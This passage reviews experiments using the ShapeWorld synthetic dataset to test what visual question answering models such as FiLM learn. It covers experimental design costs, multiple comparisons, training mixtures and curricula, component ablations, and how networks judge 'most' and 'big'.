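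The cue also affects what the test on withheld combinations measures. On test statements that mentioned a withheld pair, all the networks scored 28 to 30 percent, well below chance. Kuhnle interpreted this as overfitting to the combinations in the training data. But training had also taught the networks that such statements are false, so the low score does not show how well they could otherwise have recombined shape and colour. A better test would keep the withheld pairs out of the training statements as well as the images.

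Networks that receive only one kind of input also can't reveal shortcuts that need both. For example, a network might accept "There is a red circle" whenever the image contains something red and a circle, even if the circle is blue. The image-only and text-only networks could not use this rule, so they might score 50 percent on a dataset where it works very well. To detect it, a researcher would need to test the statement on images that contain a red object and a circle but no red circle.

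Separate scores for different kinds of true and false statements can reveal other problems. In their first ShapeWorld experiments, Kuhnle and Copestake tested a simple network that multiplies a summary of the image by a summary of the text. It correctly rejected 97 to 98 percent of the spatial statements in which the program had swapped the direction, such as "left" for "right", but it accepted fewer than half of the true statements with specific descriptions and almost none of those with only general ones. The high score on swapped directions is weak evidence that the network understood direction, because it mostly answered "false". Its overall accuracy was between 52 and 57 percent.

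### What the runs cost

The number of possible configurations grows very quickly. Suppose a researcher wants to vary three factors: the number of objects, the amount of overlap and the number of withheld combinations. If each factor has five levels, testing every combination takes

$$5 \times 5 \times 5 = 125$$

cells, where a cell is one choice of level for each factor. Statisticians call this a full factorial design. With five seeds per cell, it requires 625 training runs.

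In Kuhnle's experiments, most ShapeWorld networks took two to three hours to train for 100,000 steps on one graphics processor. At 2.5 hours each, 625 runs would take about 1,560 hours, or 65 days. On CLEVR, most networks that learned from the raw images took 19 to 26 hours for the same number of steps. At that speed, the 625 runs would take one processor about 19 months.

Kuhnle found that generating ShapeWorld data took much longer than training on it, so he made each dataset once and reused it. Runs with different seeds can share a dataset, but a full design that changes the training data in every cell still needs 125 datasets.

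A cheaper design starts from one standard cell and varies one factor at a time. Each factor has four other levels, so this takes

$$1 + 3 \times 4 = 13$$

cells, or 65 runs. At 2.5 hours per run, they would take about a week. The drawback is that this design misses interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Here is an invented example with two levels of two factors:

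| Accuracy in percent (invented) | No overlap | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Few objects | 98 | 96 |
| Many objects | 95 | 70 |

Starting from few objects without overlap, a researcher who changes one factor at a time finds that overlap costs 2 points and that many objects cost 3. If the effects simply added up, accuracy with both would be 93 percent. It is actually 70, but the researcher never tests that cell. The interaction is the difference between the effect of overlap with many objects and its effect with few:

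$$(70 - 95) - (96 - 98) = -23.$$

Some designs fall between these extremes. Using only the lowest and highest levels of each of the three factors gives $2^3 = 8$ cells, which is enough to detect interactions between those levels but not a problem that appears only at intermediate levels. A Latin square covers all five levels of each factor in 25 cells, with each level of one factor occurring exactly once with each level of every other factor. If a network fails whenever two particular levels occur together, one of the 25 cells will show the failure, but identifying the pair requires further runs.

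The number of training runs also depends on whether the question is about a trained network or an architecture. If all three factors affect only the test images, the researcher can train five networks, one per seed, and test each on all 125 configurations. This takes 5 training runs instead of 625. The researcher needs all 625 only when each configuration requires its own training data, as it does for questions about whether an architecture can learn the task.

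Kuhnle trained each model three times on each dataset and followed up only a few results with further variations. He saw it as a major advantage that each run needs little computing power, because this lets university groups study models' abilities without the hardware needed for large benchmarks.

### Differences that arise by chance

With many cells, some will show a difference even if there is none. Suppose two architectures are equally good everywhere, and a researcher compares them in each of 125 cells using a statistical test with the usual 5 percent threshold. On average, about six cells will show a "significant" difference. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one such result is

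$$1 - 0.95^{125} \approx 0.998.$$

Even with 13 cells, it is 49 percent.

A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/125 = 0.0004. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5 percent but makes small real differences harder to detect.

Kuhnle illustrates the problem with a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A brain scan consists of a very large number of separate measurements, and without a correction for that number, the standard analysis found significant activity in the dead fish.

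Looking for the worst cell has a similar effect. Suppose a network's true accuracy is the same in all 125 cells, but individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run per cell, the lowest score will typically be about 5 points below average. Averaging five runs per cell reduces that gap to about 2.3 points. Repeating runs with different seeds therefore helps distinguish a real weakness from an unlucky run.

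A large test set does not solve the problem of variation between training runs. Kuhnle cites a 2018 experiment in which Reimers and Gurevych compared a language-processing architecture with itself. When they compared two individual trained networks, they found significant differences more often than the expected 5 percent of the time. This kind of test accounts for the limited number of test items but does not account for variation between runs. When they compared the scores from many runs instead, the rate was about 5 percent.

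Selective reporting makes chance findings more misleading. A researcher who has run 125 cells could publish only the three in which a new model wins, and readers would not know about the others. Kuhnle cites a review of papers from a leading machine learning conference in 2017. Only about a third of those papers gave confidence intervals, and 3 percent reported a formal statistical comparison.

A configurable generator makes it easy to run many comparisons and to check the results. A researcher can explore freely, write down the most interesting result as a prediction, and rerun only the cells that prediction covers, using new seeds and newly generated data. The report should still list every cell, including those that showed no effect.

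### The case for fixed benchmarks

A fixed dataset lets people compare results over many years. The CLEVR scores of stacked attention, FiLM and NS-VQA are comparable because all three models answered questions from the same dataset. If every laboratory chose its own configurations, a new model might look better only because its data were easier. Tests aimed at the weaknesses of older models may also favour a new model whose designers set out to fix those weaknesses.

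This problem affected Kuhnle's own work. Between one part of his thesis and another, FiLM's results improved on some kinds of statement and worsened on others. He attributes some of the differences to model settings and to the older version of ShapeWorld used in the earlier experiments. He therefore advises readers to compare results only within the same set-up and not to treat them as absolute scores.

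A laboratory can avoid much of this by publishing the version of the generator, its settings and the items it produced. Others can then use those items as a fixed benchmark. Developers may start to tune their models to them, as with any other benchmark, but new items are then fairly easy to generate. Kuhnle wanted to keep fixed datasets for comparing systems, and he recommended unit tests for finding out what the systems can do.

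### Do abstract tests measure the right thing?

Success with coloured shapes may not predict success with photographs. Kuhnle and Copestake accept this, and describe artificial data as "a necessary, though not in itself sufficient benchmark" for genuine language understanding. But it may not even be necessary for some systems. A model pretrained on photographs might count people well but fail on abstract shapes because they look unfamiliar.

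Another problem is that abilities, unlike functions in software, have no definite beginning and end. Counting can be split into counting scattered shapes, counting shapes in rows and counting among distractors, and it is itself part of arithmetic. Kuhnle acknowledges that researchers can nearly always divide a test further. A verdict such as "the network can count" therefore depends on how finely the researcher divided the test. Stating the range tested, for example "counts up to five shapes that do not overlap", is more accurate.

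A simpler task can be harder to learn. Kuhnle included images with a single shape as a basic check that any reasonable network should pass. His version of the relation network did not reliably learn this task within 100,000 training steps, but it reached 99 percent accuracy after 90,000 steps when the images contained two shapes. Anyone who had run only the one-shape test might have concluded that the architecture could not learn to recognise shapes.

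Kuhnle's presumption that an ability is absent creates a further difficulty, because nearly every system fails somewhere. A researcher who keeps inventing harder tests will eventually find a failure, as Mouselinos and colleagues did with CLEVR models, but such a failure is weak evidence of how often the network goes wrong. Estimating that rate requires a random sample from a distribution chosen in advance. Setting the pass mark beforehand also helps, so that a network that reaches it is credited with the ability within the range tested. Successes need the same caution, because a researcher who trains enough networks may eventually get one that passes by luck.

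### Similar proposals

Other researchers have proposed related methods, mainly for language. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, tests language models for one ability at a time. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, 2025) adapts CheckList's methods to large language models. It describes three kinds of CheckList test: simple items that target one behaviour, changes to the input that should leave the answer the same, and changes that should shift the answer in a known direction.

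CheckList is still influential. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) treats it as a forerunner of current methods for testing language models in business. *AutoTestForge* (2025) lists versions of CheckList for translation, hate speech detection and medicine, but notes that CheckList's templates take a lot of work and that it has trouble capturing interactions between abilities. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach, turning developers' published safety claims into test prompts and then varying them.

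Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets in 2020. To build one, experts make small changes to existing test items, usually changing the correct answer. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) applies a similar principle to realistic computer-generated scenes. It has about 22 versions of each of 80 scenes, made by changing one thing at a time, such as an object's colour or the number of objects. Having many versions of each scene lets Delisle and Perona separate the difficulty of the scene from the difficulty of the change. This control takes more work than it does with ShapeWorld's shapes, because the image generator sometimes altered other things too. One author had to check every image, and they discarded 511 of the 2,287 attempted changes.

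## What did the FiLM model learn when each kind of statement was tested separately?

FiLM, which scales and shifts its image features based on the question, scored 97.7 percent on CLEVR. In *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?*, Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake (2018) used ShapeWorld to test whether FiLM could learn each kind of statement separately. It learned several kinds almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on most statements about relations between objects.

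FiLM was chosen because it is simple, its code is public, and it does not need functional programs. Its standard settings also worked on ShapeWorld data, except for the network that processes images. FiLM normally uses one pretrained on photographs, and with that network it scored only 65 to 70 percent on simple existence statements. With a small convolutional network trained from scratch, it scored 100 percent. On CLEVR, the two versions had done about equally well.

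### A new network for each kind of statement

Kuhnle and colleagues made a separate true/false dataset for each kind of statement, with 500,000 training items and 10,000 each for validation and testing. They trained a new FiLM network on each dataset for 100,000 steps.

Most training images contained 1 to 4, 6 to 9 or 11 to 14 non-overlapping objects. Test images could also contain 5, 10 or 15 objects and six withheld combinations: red squares, green triangles, blue circles, yellow rectangles, magenta crosses and cyan ellipses. The table gives FiLM's accuracy in percent.

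| Kind of statement | Example | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential, one object in the image | "There is a red square" | 100.0 | 87.2 |
| Existential | "There is a red square" | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Logical | "There is a cyan square or a circle is green" | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Numbers | "At least two shapes are green" | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Quantifiers | "More than half the pentagons are red" | 97.7 | 97.0 |
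| Simple spatial, two objects in the image | "A square is to the left of a circle" | 85.1 | 61.3 |
| Relational | "A red cross is to the left of a yellow shape" | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| Implicit relational | "The left circle is blue" | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Superlatives | "The lowermost yellow shape is a circle" | 50.8 | 50.2 |

With 10,000 items, the standard error near 50 percent is half a percentage point, so the relational and superlative scores are indistinguishable from guessing. The relational dataset also includes comparisons of distance, size, shade, shape and colour. FiLM still failed when the researchers trained it on only some of the relations, such as the spatial ones, so this variety does not fully explain the failure.

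The FiLM model learned spatial relations slowly, even with just two objects. Its accuracy stayed near 75 percent for about 50,000 steps and was still improving when training stopped. It mastered existential statements within 10,000 steps, and logical, number and quantifier statements after about 60,000.

FiLM had the most trouble with withheld combinations on the two simplest datasets. Their images contain exactly one or two objects, so new numbers of objects cannot explain the drop in test accuracy. Kuhnle and colleagues suggest that these images did too little to make FiLM separate colour from shape. If an image contains only a red circle, a network can learn "red circle" as a single pattern. In a crowded image, other red things and other circles may force it to tell the two apart.

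The ranking of two older networks depended on the kind of statement. The simpler one joined a summary of the image to a summary of the text, and the other used stacked attention. On number statements, the stacked attention network scored 99.1 percent on the validation items and the simpler network scored 75.0 percent. On logical statements, the simpler network was slightly ahead, with 79.7 percent against 76.5 percent. FiLM beat both by more than 20 points on logical statements, but its lead on simple spatial statements was under 4 points.

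### Overlapping shapes

When up to 25 percent of a shape's area could overlap with another shape, FiLM scored 99.7 percent on existential statements but only 55.2 percent on number statements. Lowering the limit to 17.5 percent did not improve accuracy on number statements, and lowering it to 10 percent improved it only slightly. With a limit of 5 percent, accuracy rose to about 73 percent.

Kuhnle and colleagues suspect that FiLM had trouble recognising a shape against another coloured shape, because shapes usually appeared against black. The overlaps did not make counting impossible, since FiLM learned the number statements too when the researchers added existential statements about overlapping shapes to the training data.

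### Mixing in easier statements

CLEVR mixes simple and difficult questions, so Kuhnle and colleagues tested whether the simple ones might help a network learn the rest. They combined existential, logical, number and quantifier statements with one of the three kinds that FiLM had failed to learn. FiLM then learned the difficult kind too. It also learned implicit relational statements and superlatives together, but it failed on most mixtures with two or more difficult kinds. In a poster about the study, Kuhnle and colleagues add that FiLM can learn such mixtures if the difficult statements make up a small enough share.

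None of the four easier kinds of statement involves a relation between two objects. They may therefore have helped by teaching FiLM to recognise shapes and colours and connect them with words, which it had not learned from relational statements alone. One could test this by training FiLM on existential statements and then switching to relational ones. The researchers tried a similar sequence for number statements with overlapping shapes, and it worked.

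FiLM's accuracy rose to about 95 percent when relational statements were mixed with simple spatial ones in equal parts. The simple statements alone cannot account for this, because even if FiLM got all of them right, it would need 90 percent on the relational ones to score 95 percent overall.

Small changes to this mixture undid the improvement. The researchers tried seven proportions, with simple spatial statements making up 45 to 60 percent of the data, and FiLM stayed at chance at both ends of that range. It also stayed at chance when the relational half included negated relations.

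The failure at 60 percent is puzzling because that mixture had more easy statements and still had plenty of relational ones. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that what language models learn can change abruptly with the proportions of their training data. But a single threshold would explain failure on only one side of the even mixture.

Chance is another possible explanation. Kuhnle and colleagues show one learning curve for each proportion, without repeated runs. If success depended on the random seed, a few of the seven runs would probably fail whatever the proportions. The researchers suggest instead that sensitivity to the training data may explain some of the instability that people blame on seeds. Several runs at each proportion would help to separate these explanations.

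### Training on easier statements first

Kuhnle and colleagues then took the network they had trained on simple spatial statements and trained it for another 100,000 steps on relational ones. Its accuracy passed 85 percent within 20,000 steps and reached about 95 percent. With negated relations, it took 40,000 steps to pass 85 percent but also reached about 95 percent, even though mixed training had failed on those statements.

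The network that scored 50.6 percent therefore had enough capacity to solve the task, since the pretrained network solved it with the same architecture and number of weights. Training from random weights on relational statements alone did not produce weights that solve it.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the pretrained network trained for 200,000 steps in total and the original one for 100,000. FiLM's long plateau on simple spatial statements suggests that it might eventually have made progress on relational ones too. But FiLM reached about 95 percent within 100,000 steps when trained on the even mixture, so extra training was not essential.

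Pretraining may also look more reliable than it is because the researchers tried fewer variations of it than of mixing, always with 100,000 steps of pretraining. In addition, the scores of about 95 percent are validation scores. Before further training, the network trained on simple spatial statements scored only 61.3 percent on its own test set, and the paper does not report whether it handled withheld combinations better afterward.

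Later work with larger models found similar effects. In *Euclid* (2024), multimodal language models trained only on hard pictures failed to learn to judge whether a point lies on a line. They learned the task when trained on a mixture of three difficulty levels, and training in stages from easy to hard was more efficient.

Training on easy examples does not always help a model learn hard ones. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), researchers trained a language model with reinforcement learning to find paths through graphs. When they mixed the hardest graphs in equal parts with either of two easier kinds, the average reward stopped rising at about 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that large gaps in difficulty delay learning, while a more gradual range lets progress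 on easier problems carry over to harder ones. A large gap in difficulty might also explain why mixing simple spatial statements with negated relations failed, although FiLM was not trained with reinforcement learning.

### The argument against "datasets as tasks"

FiLM's success depended on details of the mixture of training examples that researchers can hardly control in real-world data. Kuhnle and colleagues took this as evidence against the assumption behind large mixed datasets, such as the VQA Dataset, that a network will pick up all the necessary abilities if it sees enough examples. They recommended giving up the idea of "datasets as tasks" and spending less effort on building models for existing datasets and more on analysing how models behave.

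The experiments give good reason to distrust conclusions from a single dataset. A researcher who used only the even mixture of simple spatial and relational statements would have concluded that FiLM learns relations well, while one who used only the 45 percent mixture would have concluded that it cannot learn them.

These results are weaker evidence against training networks on large mixed datasets. Mixing often made relational statements learnable, and it may be part of the reason FiLM did so well on CLEVR. The researchers also questioned "the effectiveness of data", a phrase they took from a 2009 article by Halevy, Norvig and Pereira and connected with the belief that more data improves performance. But they compared kinds and mixtures of statements without testing whether more data would have helped.

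Every network in the study was trained on ShapeWorld data, so the results concern what the FiLM architecture can learn from that data. They provide no direct evidence about what a FiLM network trained on CLEVR has learned. FiLM did not learn these relational statements from random weights, on this data alone, within 100,000 steps, which is a narrower finding than that FiLM does not understand relations.

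### Relations that FiLM did learn

Other researchers found relational tasks that FiLM could learn without easier examples. Pezzelle and Fernández (2019), in *Is the Red Square Big?*, trained it on statements such as "The yellow triangle is the biggest triangle", with only 16,000 training items. Its accuracy averaged 99.9 percent over three runs, and the paper contrasts this with the 2018 result.

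Pezzelle and Fernández's task was easier in some ways. It involved only size, and they made false statements by swapping "biggest" and "smallest", so the object in question was always one or the other and the network only had to tell which. To judge "The lowermost yellow shape is a circle", FiLM would have to find the lowermost yellow shape and then check whether it is a circle. Pezzelle and Fernández also tried 16 combinations of training settings and kept the best, while Kuhnle and colleagues used FiLM's default settings.

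The SQOOP questions of Bahdanau and colleagues are closer to the spatial statements in ShapeWorld, and FiLM learned them almost perfectly when training covered every pair of characters. But FiLM had twice as many training examples on SQOOP, and each question named two specific characters. In ShapeWorld, "a yellow shape" may match several objects, so the network may have to check more pairs of objects.

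Pezzelle and Fernández also tested whether FiLM understood "big" and "small" as relative words. In their hardest task, a rectangle counts as big if it is large compared with the other rectangles in the image. The threshold is

$$T = \text{Max} - k\,(\text{Max} - \text{Min}),$$

where Max and Min are the largest and smallest areas among those rectangles, and $k$ varies around 0.29. If the areas run from 40 to 100 and $k$ is 0.29, a rectangle is big when its area is above about 83.

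FiLM averaged 87.9 percent on this task, but a rule based only on which objects are the biggest and smallest of their shape could score 92 percent. The researchers therefore made a test set with no statements about those objects, and FiLM's accuracy fell to 65.1 percent. More borderline cases may explain some of the drop, but the stacked attention model probably relied on shortcuts, since its accuracy fell from 77.5 to 47.8 percent.

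They then trained new networks on data in which "big" appeared only with circles and rectangles, and "small" only with squares and triangles. FiLM scored 84.9 percent on familiar pairs of words and 15.3 percent when the pairs were swapped. A network that ignores the adjective should show almost the same drop, from 84.9 to 15.1 percent, because it gives the same answer to "big circle" and "small circle" when the correct answers are opposite. FiLM did not need to use the adjective during training, because the shape always determined it.

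### A version of FiLM with different results

In the thesis he submitted in August 2019, Kuhnle reported very different results for a modified version of FiLM. This version did worse on logical statements and withheld combinations, but much better on some relations. The table gives accuracy in percent. The thesis figure for logical statements is a weighted average of the separate scores for statements that mention shapes, colours or both.

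| Test | FiLM, 2018 study | FiLM variant, thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Existential, no overlap | 100.0 | 99 |
| Existential, overlap | 99.7 | 97 |
| Logical, no overlap | 99.9 | about 76 |
| Numbers, overlap | 55.2 | about 90 |
| Superlatives (thesis: spatial only, with overlap) | 50.8 | 97 |
| Existential, test set with six withheld combinations | 99.9 | 85 |

Most of the thesis experiments allowed shapes to overlap, and the variant scored about 73 percent on logical statements with overlaps allowed. Removing the overlaps raised its accuracy by at most 3 to 4 points, so overlap explains little of the gap to 99.9 percent.

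The larger number of withheld combinations in the thesis does not explain the difference on the test sets either. The variant still scored 85 percent when Kuhnle withheld only the original six combinations and removed the overlaps, compared with 79 percent when ten or more were withheld.

The two networks also had different settings. Kuhnle wanted to compare several architectures fairly, so he gave their shared parts the same design. In FiLM, he reduced the part that reads the statement from 4,096 units to 512. The part that processes the image had three layers instead of six and produced an 8 by 8 grid of positions. In the 2018 study, halving a 64-pixel image twice would give a finer grid of 16 by 16.

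Changing the settings can affect accuracy even when the data stays the same. On CLEVR, the original settings gave about 96 percent with both pretrained image features and raw images. The shared settings gave 88 percent with pretrained features and 84 percent with raw images.

A coarser grid could make shapes harder to recognise without affecting colours much, which would fit the variant's errors on logical statements. It was right 99 percent of the time when a statement mentioned only colours, but 58 percent when it mentioned only shapes. Difficulty recognising shapes doesn't fully explain this, because the variant scored 95 percent on existential statements that mentioned only a shape. Two independent judgments with that accuracy would both be right about 90 percent of the time, since $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$. The network trained on logical statements must have either learned shapes less well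 or had trouble combining two judgments. Accuracy also depended on the connecting word, and was about 80 percent for "and" and 65 percent for "if and only if".

The results on withheld combinations are harder to reconcile. The 2018 existential test set contained enough of them to reveal a weakness, since the simple network that joined the two summaries fell from 100 to 81.1 percent on it. Yet FiLM made only about 10 errors in 10,000 items.

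The variant scored 28 to 30 percent on statements that named a withheld combination, partly because simple statements of this kind were always false in its training data. The 2018 study used an older version of ShapeWorld. If that version rarely or never put withheld combinations into false training statements, FiLM would not have learned to reject them. The published descriptions are unclear about how often such training statements appeared.

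This cue cannot account for all the errors. When an existential statement mentioned only a shape, such as "There is a square", the variant's accuracy fell from 95 percent on the validation set to 68 percent on the test set. These statements name no combination the network could have learned to reject. Statements that mentioned only a colour remained easy, so the new numbers of objects were probably not the cause either. The variant seems to have recognised shapes partly by their colours, as NS-VQA did on CLEVR.

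Kuhnle attributes some of the differences to the model settings and the older version of ShapeWorld. In this explanation he mentions relational statements and quantifiers, but not logical statements or withheld combinations. In his chapter on the 2018 study, he still writes that FiLM learned simple recombination "perfectly", although he reports in the previous chapter that the variant did not.

Kuhnle and Copestake (2019), in *What is needed for simple spatial language capabilities in VQA?*, examined which parts of a network help with spatial statements, but the other differences remain unexplained. The model settings and the ShapeWorld version both changed between the two sets of experiments, so comparing the results cannot separate their effects. Training both versions of FiLM on both versions of the data, with several seeds each, would separate them. For logical statements, five seeds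 for each of the four combinations would require 20 training runs.

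## Can controlled comparisons show which part of a model matters and what strategy it uses?

Kuhnle gave several models the same settings, so they differed mainly in the core, which combines the image with the text. He and Copestake then added and removed individual pieces.

### Common settings on CLEVR

Kuhnle first ran the models on CLEVR with settings close to the published ones. A simple baseline, which summarises the image and the question separately and then joins the summaries, scored about 56 percent with pretrained image features. FiLM scored about 96 percent. Stacked attention did worse than the baseline and the relation network did no better, although both had scored much higher in other researchers' tests.

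With common settings and pretrained features, stacked attention, the relation network, FiLM and the multimodal core all scored between 83 and 88 percent. FiLM lost about 8 points, while stacked attention gained more than 25. Kuhnle suspects that the gains came from batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training. So in these runs, most of the gap between stacked attention and FiLM came from settings rather than from how they combine image and text.

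The reruns are weaker evidence about the published models, because Kuhnle had no public code for some of them and did not tune the models or train them until they stopped improving.

### Which parts help with spatial statements?

In their 2019 study of spatial language, Kuhnle and Copestake compared the baseline with the same four models. Each of the four uses a small convolutional network to turn the image into an 8 by 8 grid of positions. The relation network joins the text to each of the 4,096 pairs of positions, processes the pairs separately and adds up the results. The multimodal core, which Malinowski and Doersch introduced in 2018, does the same with single positions. Stacked attention takes two weighted averages of the positions, one after the other. FiLM scales and shifts the image features, and also mixes information between neighbouring positions.

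The researchers trained each model separately on three kinds of ShapeWorld statement, with three runs each. Explicit statements name two objects and a relation ("A square is above a circle"). Comparative statements pick out one of two matching objects ("The left square is red"), and superlative statements pick out one of two or more ("The leftmost square is red").

On explicit statements, FiLM scored about 77 percent and the relation network 74 percent, while the multimodal core and stacked attention stayed within 5 points of the baseline. On comparative and superlative statements, FiLM and the relation network scored about 97 percent. The multimodal core scored 78 percent on comparative statements and 85 percent on superlative ones, and stacked attention was barely better than the baseline on both. Models that had been within 5 points of one another on CLEVR now differed by 20 points or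 more in some cases.

The low scores on explicit statements seem to come more from difficulty recognising shapes than from difficulty judging the relations between them. FiLM was right 95 percent of the time on statements like "A red shape is above a blue shape", but only about 66 percent of the time on statements like "A square is above a circle".

FiLM and the relation network also both attach a coordinate map to the image features, giving each position two numbers that specify its place in the image. This map is unrelated to either model's main idea. Kuhnle and Copestake added it to the other models and removed it from these two.

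The multimodal core and the relation network did equally well with the map and equally badly without it. They differ mainly in that the relation network processes pairs of positions while the multimodal core processes single positions, so the pairing did not help here, even though it roughly doubled the training time. This makes sense because summing the results over all pairs discards where each pair was. Unless the features carry some information about location, the network can't tell which member of a pair is on the left.

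The map also raised stacked attention to 91 percent on comparative statements and to about the level of the best models on superlative ones, but it did not help with explicit statements.

FiLM did just as well without the map. Kuhnle and Copestake traced this to its convolutions, which combine each position with its eight neighbours. After four such layers, each position can hold information from a region nine positions wide, so the network can compute relative positions from the grid itself.

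Convolutions improved the multimodal core only when the model also used FiLM's scaling and shifting to bring in the text. With both changes, the model scored about 4 points higher on explicit statements than with the coordinate map.

Experiments on the baseline showed a similar interaction. Joining the text to the image features before summarising the image, instead of afterwards, made no difference by itself, so a researcher who tried only this change would have concluded that it was useless. Convolutions with scaling and shifting added 2 to 4 points. All of these changes together raised the baseline to about 70 percent on explicit, 93 percent on comparative and 94 percent on superlative statements.

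### How far do these findings carry?

The relation module may still be useful for other tasks. In Kuhnle's thesis, the relation network scored 91 percent on statements about whether two objects have the same shape or colour, while FiLM, stacked attention and the multimodal core scored 72 to 76 percent. FiLM also has a coordinate map, so the map alone does not explain this lead. Kuhnle ran no ablations on these statements, so it is unclear whether the pairing explains it.

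The parts that helped in 2019 are also not enough by themselves. The 2018 FiLM model already had the coordinate map, the convolutions and the early use of text, but it scored at chance on relational statements. The two studies differed in their model settings, versions of ShapeWorld and data. The 2018 relational dataset mixed spatial relations with comparisons of size, shade, shape and colour, and its training images contained up to 14 objects, compared with four to ten in 2019.

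Longer training does not explain the better result. The 2019 runs lasted twice as long, but FiLM had reached 77 percent after a quarter of that time. The ablations therefore show which parts matter when the other settings allow the model to learn, but they do not identify those settings.

### How does a network judge "most"?

Knowing which parts a network needs does not show how it reaches an answer. To find its strategy, researchers can list possible strategies, work out which items each would get wrong, and test the network on those items. The errors identify a strategy only if the other plausible strategies would produce different errors.

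*The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models* (Kuhnle and Copestake, 2018) adapts a psychological experiment of this kind. In 2009, Pietroski and colleagues showed people yellow and blue dots for 200 milliseconds and asked whether most of the dots were yellow. People could compare the number of yellow dots with the number of blue ones, or pair each yellow dot with a blue one and see which colour was left over. Both methods give the same answer if carried out perfectly, so only errors can show which one was used.

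People who have no time to count can use the approximate number system, a sense of quantity that humans share with many animals. Its estimates become less precise as numbers grow, so the difficulty of a comparison depends on the ratio between the numbers. In the standard model, the estimate of a number $n$ varies around $n$ with a standard deviation of $wn$, where $w$ is a constant. The probability of correctly choosing the larger of $n_1$ and $n_2$ is then

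$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{n_1 - n_2}{w\sqrt{n_1^2 + n_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $w = 0.14$, this gives 92 percent for 4 against 3 and 75 percent for 8 against 7. It also gives 75 percent for 80 against 70, because the ratio is the same.

The test scenes contained two groups of shapes that differed in either shape or colour, with ratios from 1:2 to 7:8. The generator scattered the shapes at random, put them in mixed pairs or placed the groups on opposite sides. In half of the tests, it also chose sizes so that both groups covered the same area on average. Four possible strategies predict different results:

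| Strategy | Closer ratio | Groups on opposite sides | Equal areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | little effect | harder | little effect |
| Exact counting | little effect | little effect | little effect |
| Approximate number | harder | little effect | little effect |
| Comparing areas | harder | little effect | near chance |

Kuhnle's thesis gives the full results for two FiLM networks, one trained on statements with many numbers and quantifiers and the other only on statements with "more than half" or "less than half". Both reached about 99 percent accuracy on ordinary validation items, then judged statements such as "More than half the shapes are red" about the special scenes. The table shows the first network's accuracy in percent, with each figure based on 1,024 items.

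| Scene | 1:2 | 3:4 | 5:6 | 7:8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 97 | 91 | 85 |
| Mixed pairs | 99 | 96 | 90 | 82 |
| Opposite sides | 100 | 92 | 81 | 72 |
| Random, equal areas | 100 | 97 | 91 | 82 |

The equal-area scenes show that the network did not simply compare areas. The steady decline in accuracy at closer ratios is evidence against exact counting and fits approximate number. Accuracy kept following the predicted curve when Kuhnle tested even closer ratios with up to 21 objects, more than the network had seen in training. The network was right 75 percent of the time at a ratio of about 9:10 in random and paired scenes and 6:7 in separated ones, compared with the 7:8 often given for people.

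The effect of separating the groups is harder to explain. A pairing strategy would explain it, but would also have made the mixed pairs easiest, and accuracy was slightly higher in random scenes than in mixed pairs. Kuhnle concludes that the network relied mainly on approximate number and that arrangement and area had a smaller influence. Random scenes also look most like the training images, which may have raised accuracy on them.

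A network that counts each group but makes more mistakes in crowded scenes would show much the same decline, because a 7:8 scene always has 15 objects, while a 1:2 scene may have only three. Comparing accuracy on 2:3 and 6:9 scenes would separate the two explanations. Accuracy should be equal if the network uses approximate number, but should differ if it miscounts, because 6:9 scenes have more objects to miscount but also a larger gap between the groups.

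O'Sullivan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2019) dealt with this problem statistically in *Neural Models of the Psychosemantics of 'Most'*. They trained convolutional networks of different depths, and networks that process a series of small patches, on 18,000 images of up to 22 dots. In a regression that also included the total number of dots and the absolute difference between the groups, the ratio still predicted errors in both kinds of network. The absolute difference had no significant effect, and the total had only a small one in the patch-based networks, which did slightly better with more dots.

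Their results also show why a human-like error curve is weak evidence of a human-like strategy. For randomly scattered dots, the shallowest convolutional network had a $w$ of 0.36, close to the value of about 0.3 that Pietroski and colleagues found for people. Networks with a few more layers had values below 0.1. When the dots stood in two columns with the colours mixed, people did no better than with scattered dots, but the shallowest network became almost perfect, with a $w$ of 0.05. The researchers caution that similar error patterns can come from different procedures.

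People's strategies can also depend on the test. O'Sullivan and Steinert-Threlkeld describe a 2018 study in which Register and colleagues gave people unlimited time. Those who completed more trials were more likely to report estimating, so the approximate judgments in the original experiment may partly reflect its 360 very short trials.

Pretrained models fit the approximate number model less well. The four strongest models in *NumerosityVLM* were right about 95 percent of the time for 1 to 4 objects, 86 percent for 5 to 20 and 52 percent for 20 to 100. The test numbers from 5 upwards were spaced by roughly equal ratios, so the approximate number model would predict about the same accuracy throughout that range, not the sharp drop observed. The pretrained models also consistently underestimated numbers above 50. They did not seem to rely on total area, since keeping it constant slightly improved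 their accuracy.

A model's success can also depend on the form of the answer. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, the model that failed to count 50 or more objects could still judge whether an image with that many objects and a list of characters contained the same number of items. Its wrong counts therefore did not show that it lacked information about quantity.

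### Exact predictions for "big" and "small"

Pezzelle and Fernández calculated what certain wrong rules would score. In one of their tasks, an object is big if it is large compared with everything else in the image. FiLM scored 93 percent and stacked attention 94 percent. A network could do well by treating "big" as "biggest" and "small" as "smallest", so the researchers made a test set with no questions about the biggest or smallest object. That rule would score 50 percent on this set, but both networks scored about 87 percent.

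Most of the drop to 87 percent probably comes from borderline cases. The threshold for "big" varied slightly from image to image, as it does between people, so even the best fixed threshold would score only 97 percent on the ordinary test and 92 percent on the hard one. This is good evidence that both networks had learned to apply a threshold to the whole scene.

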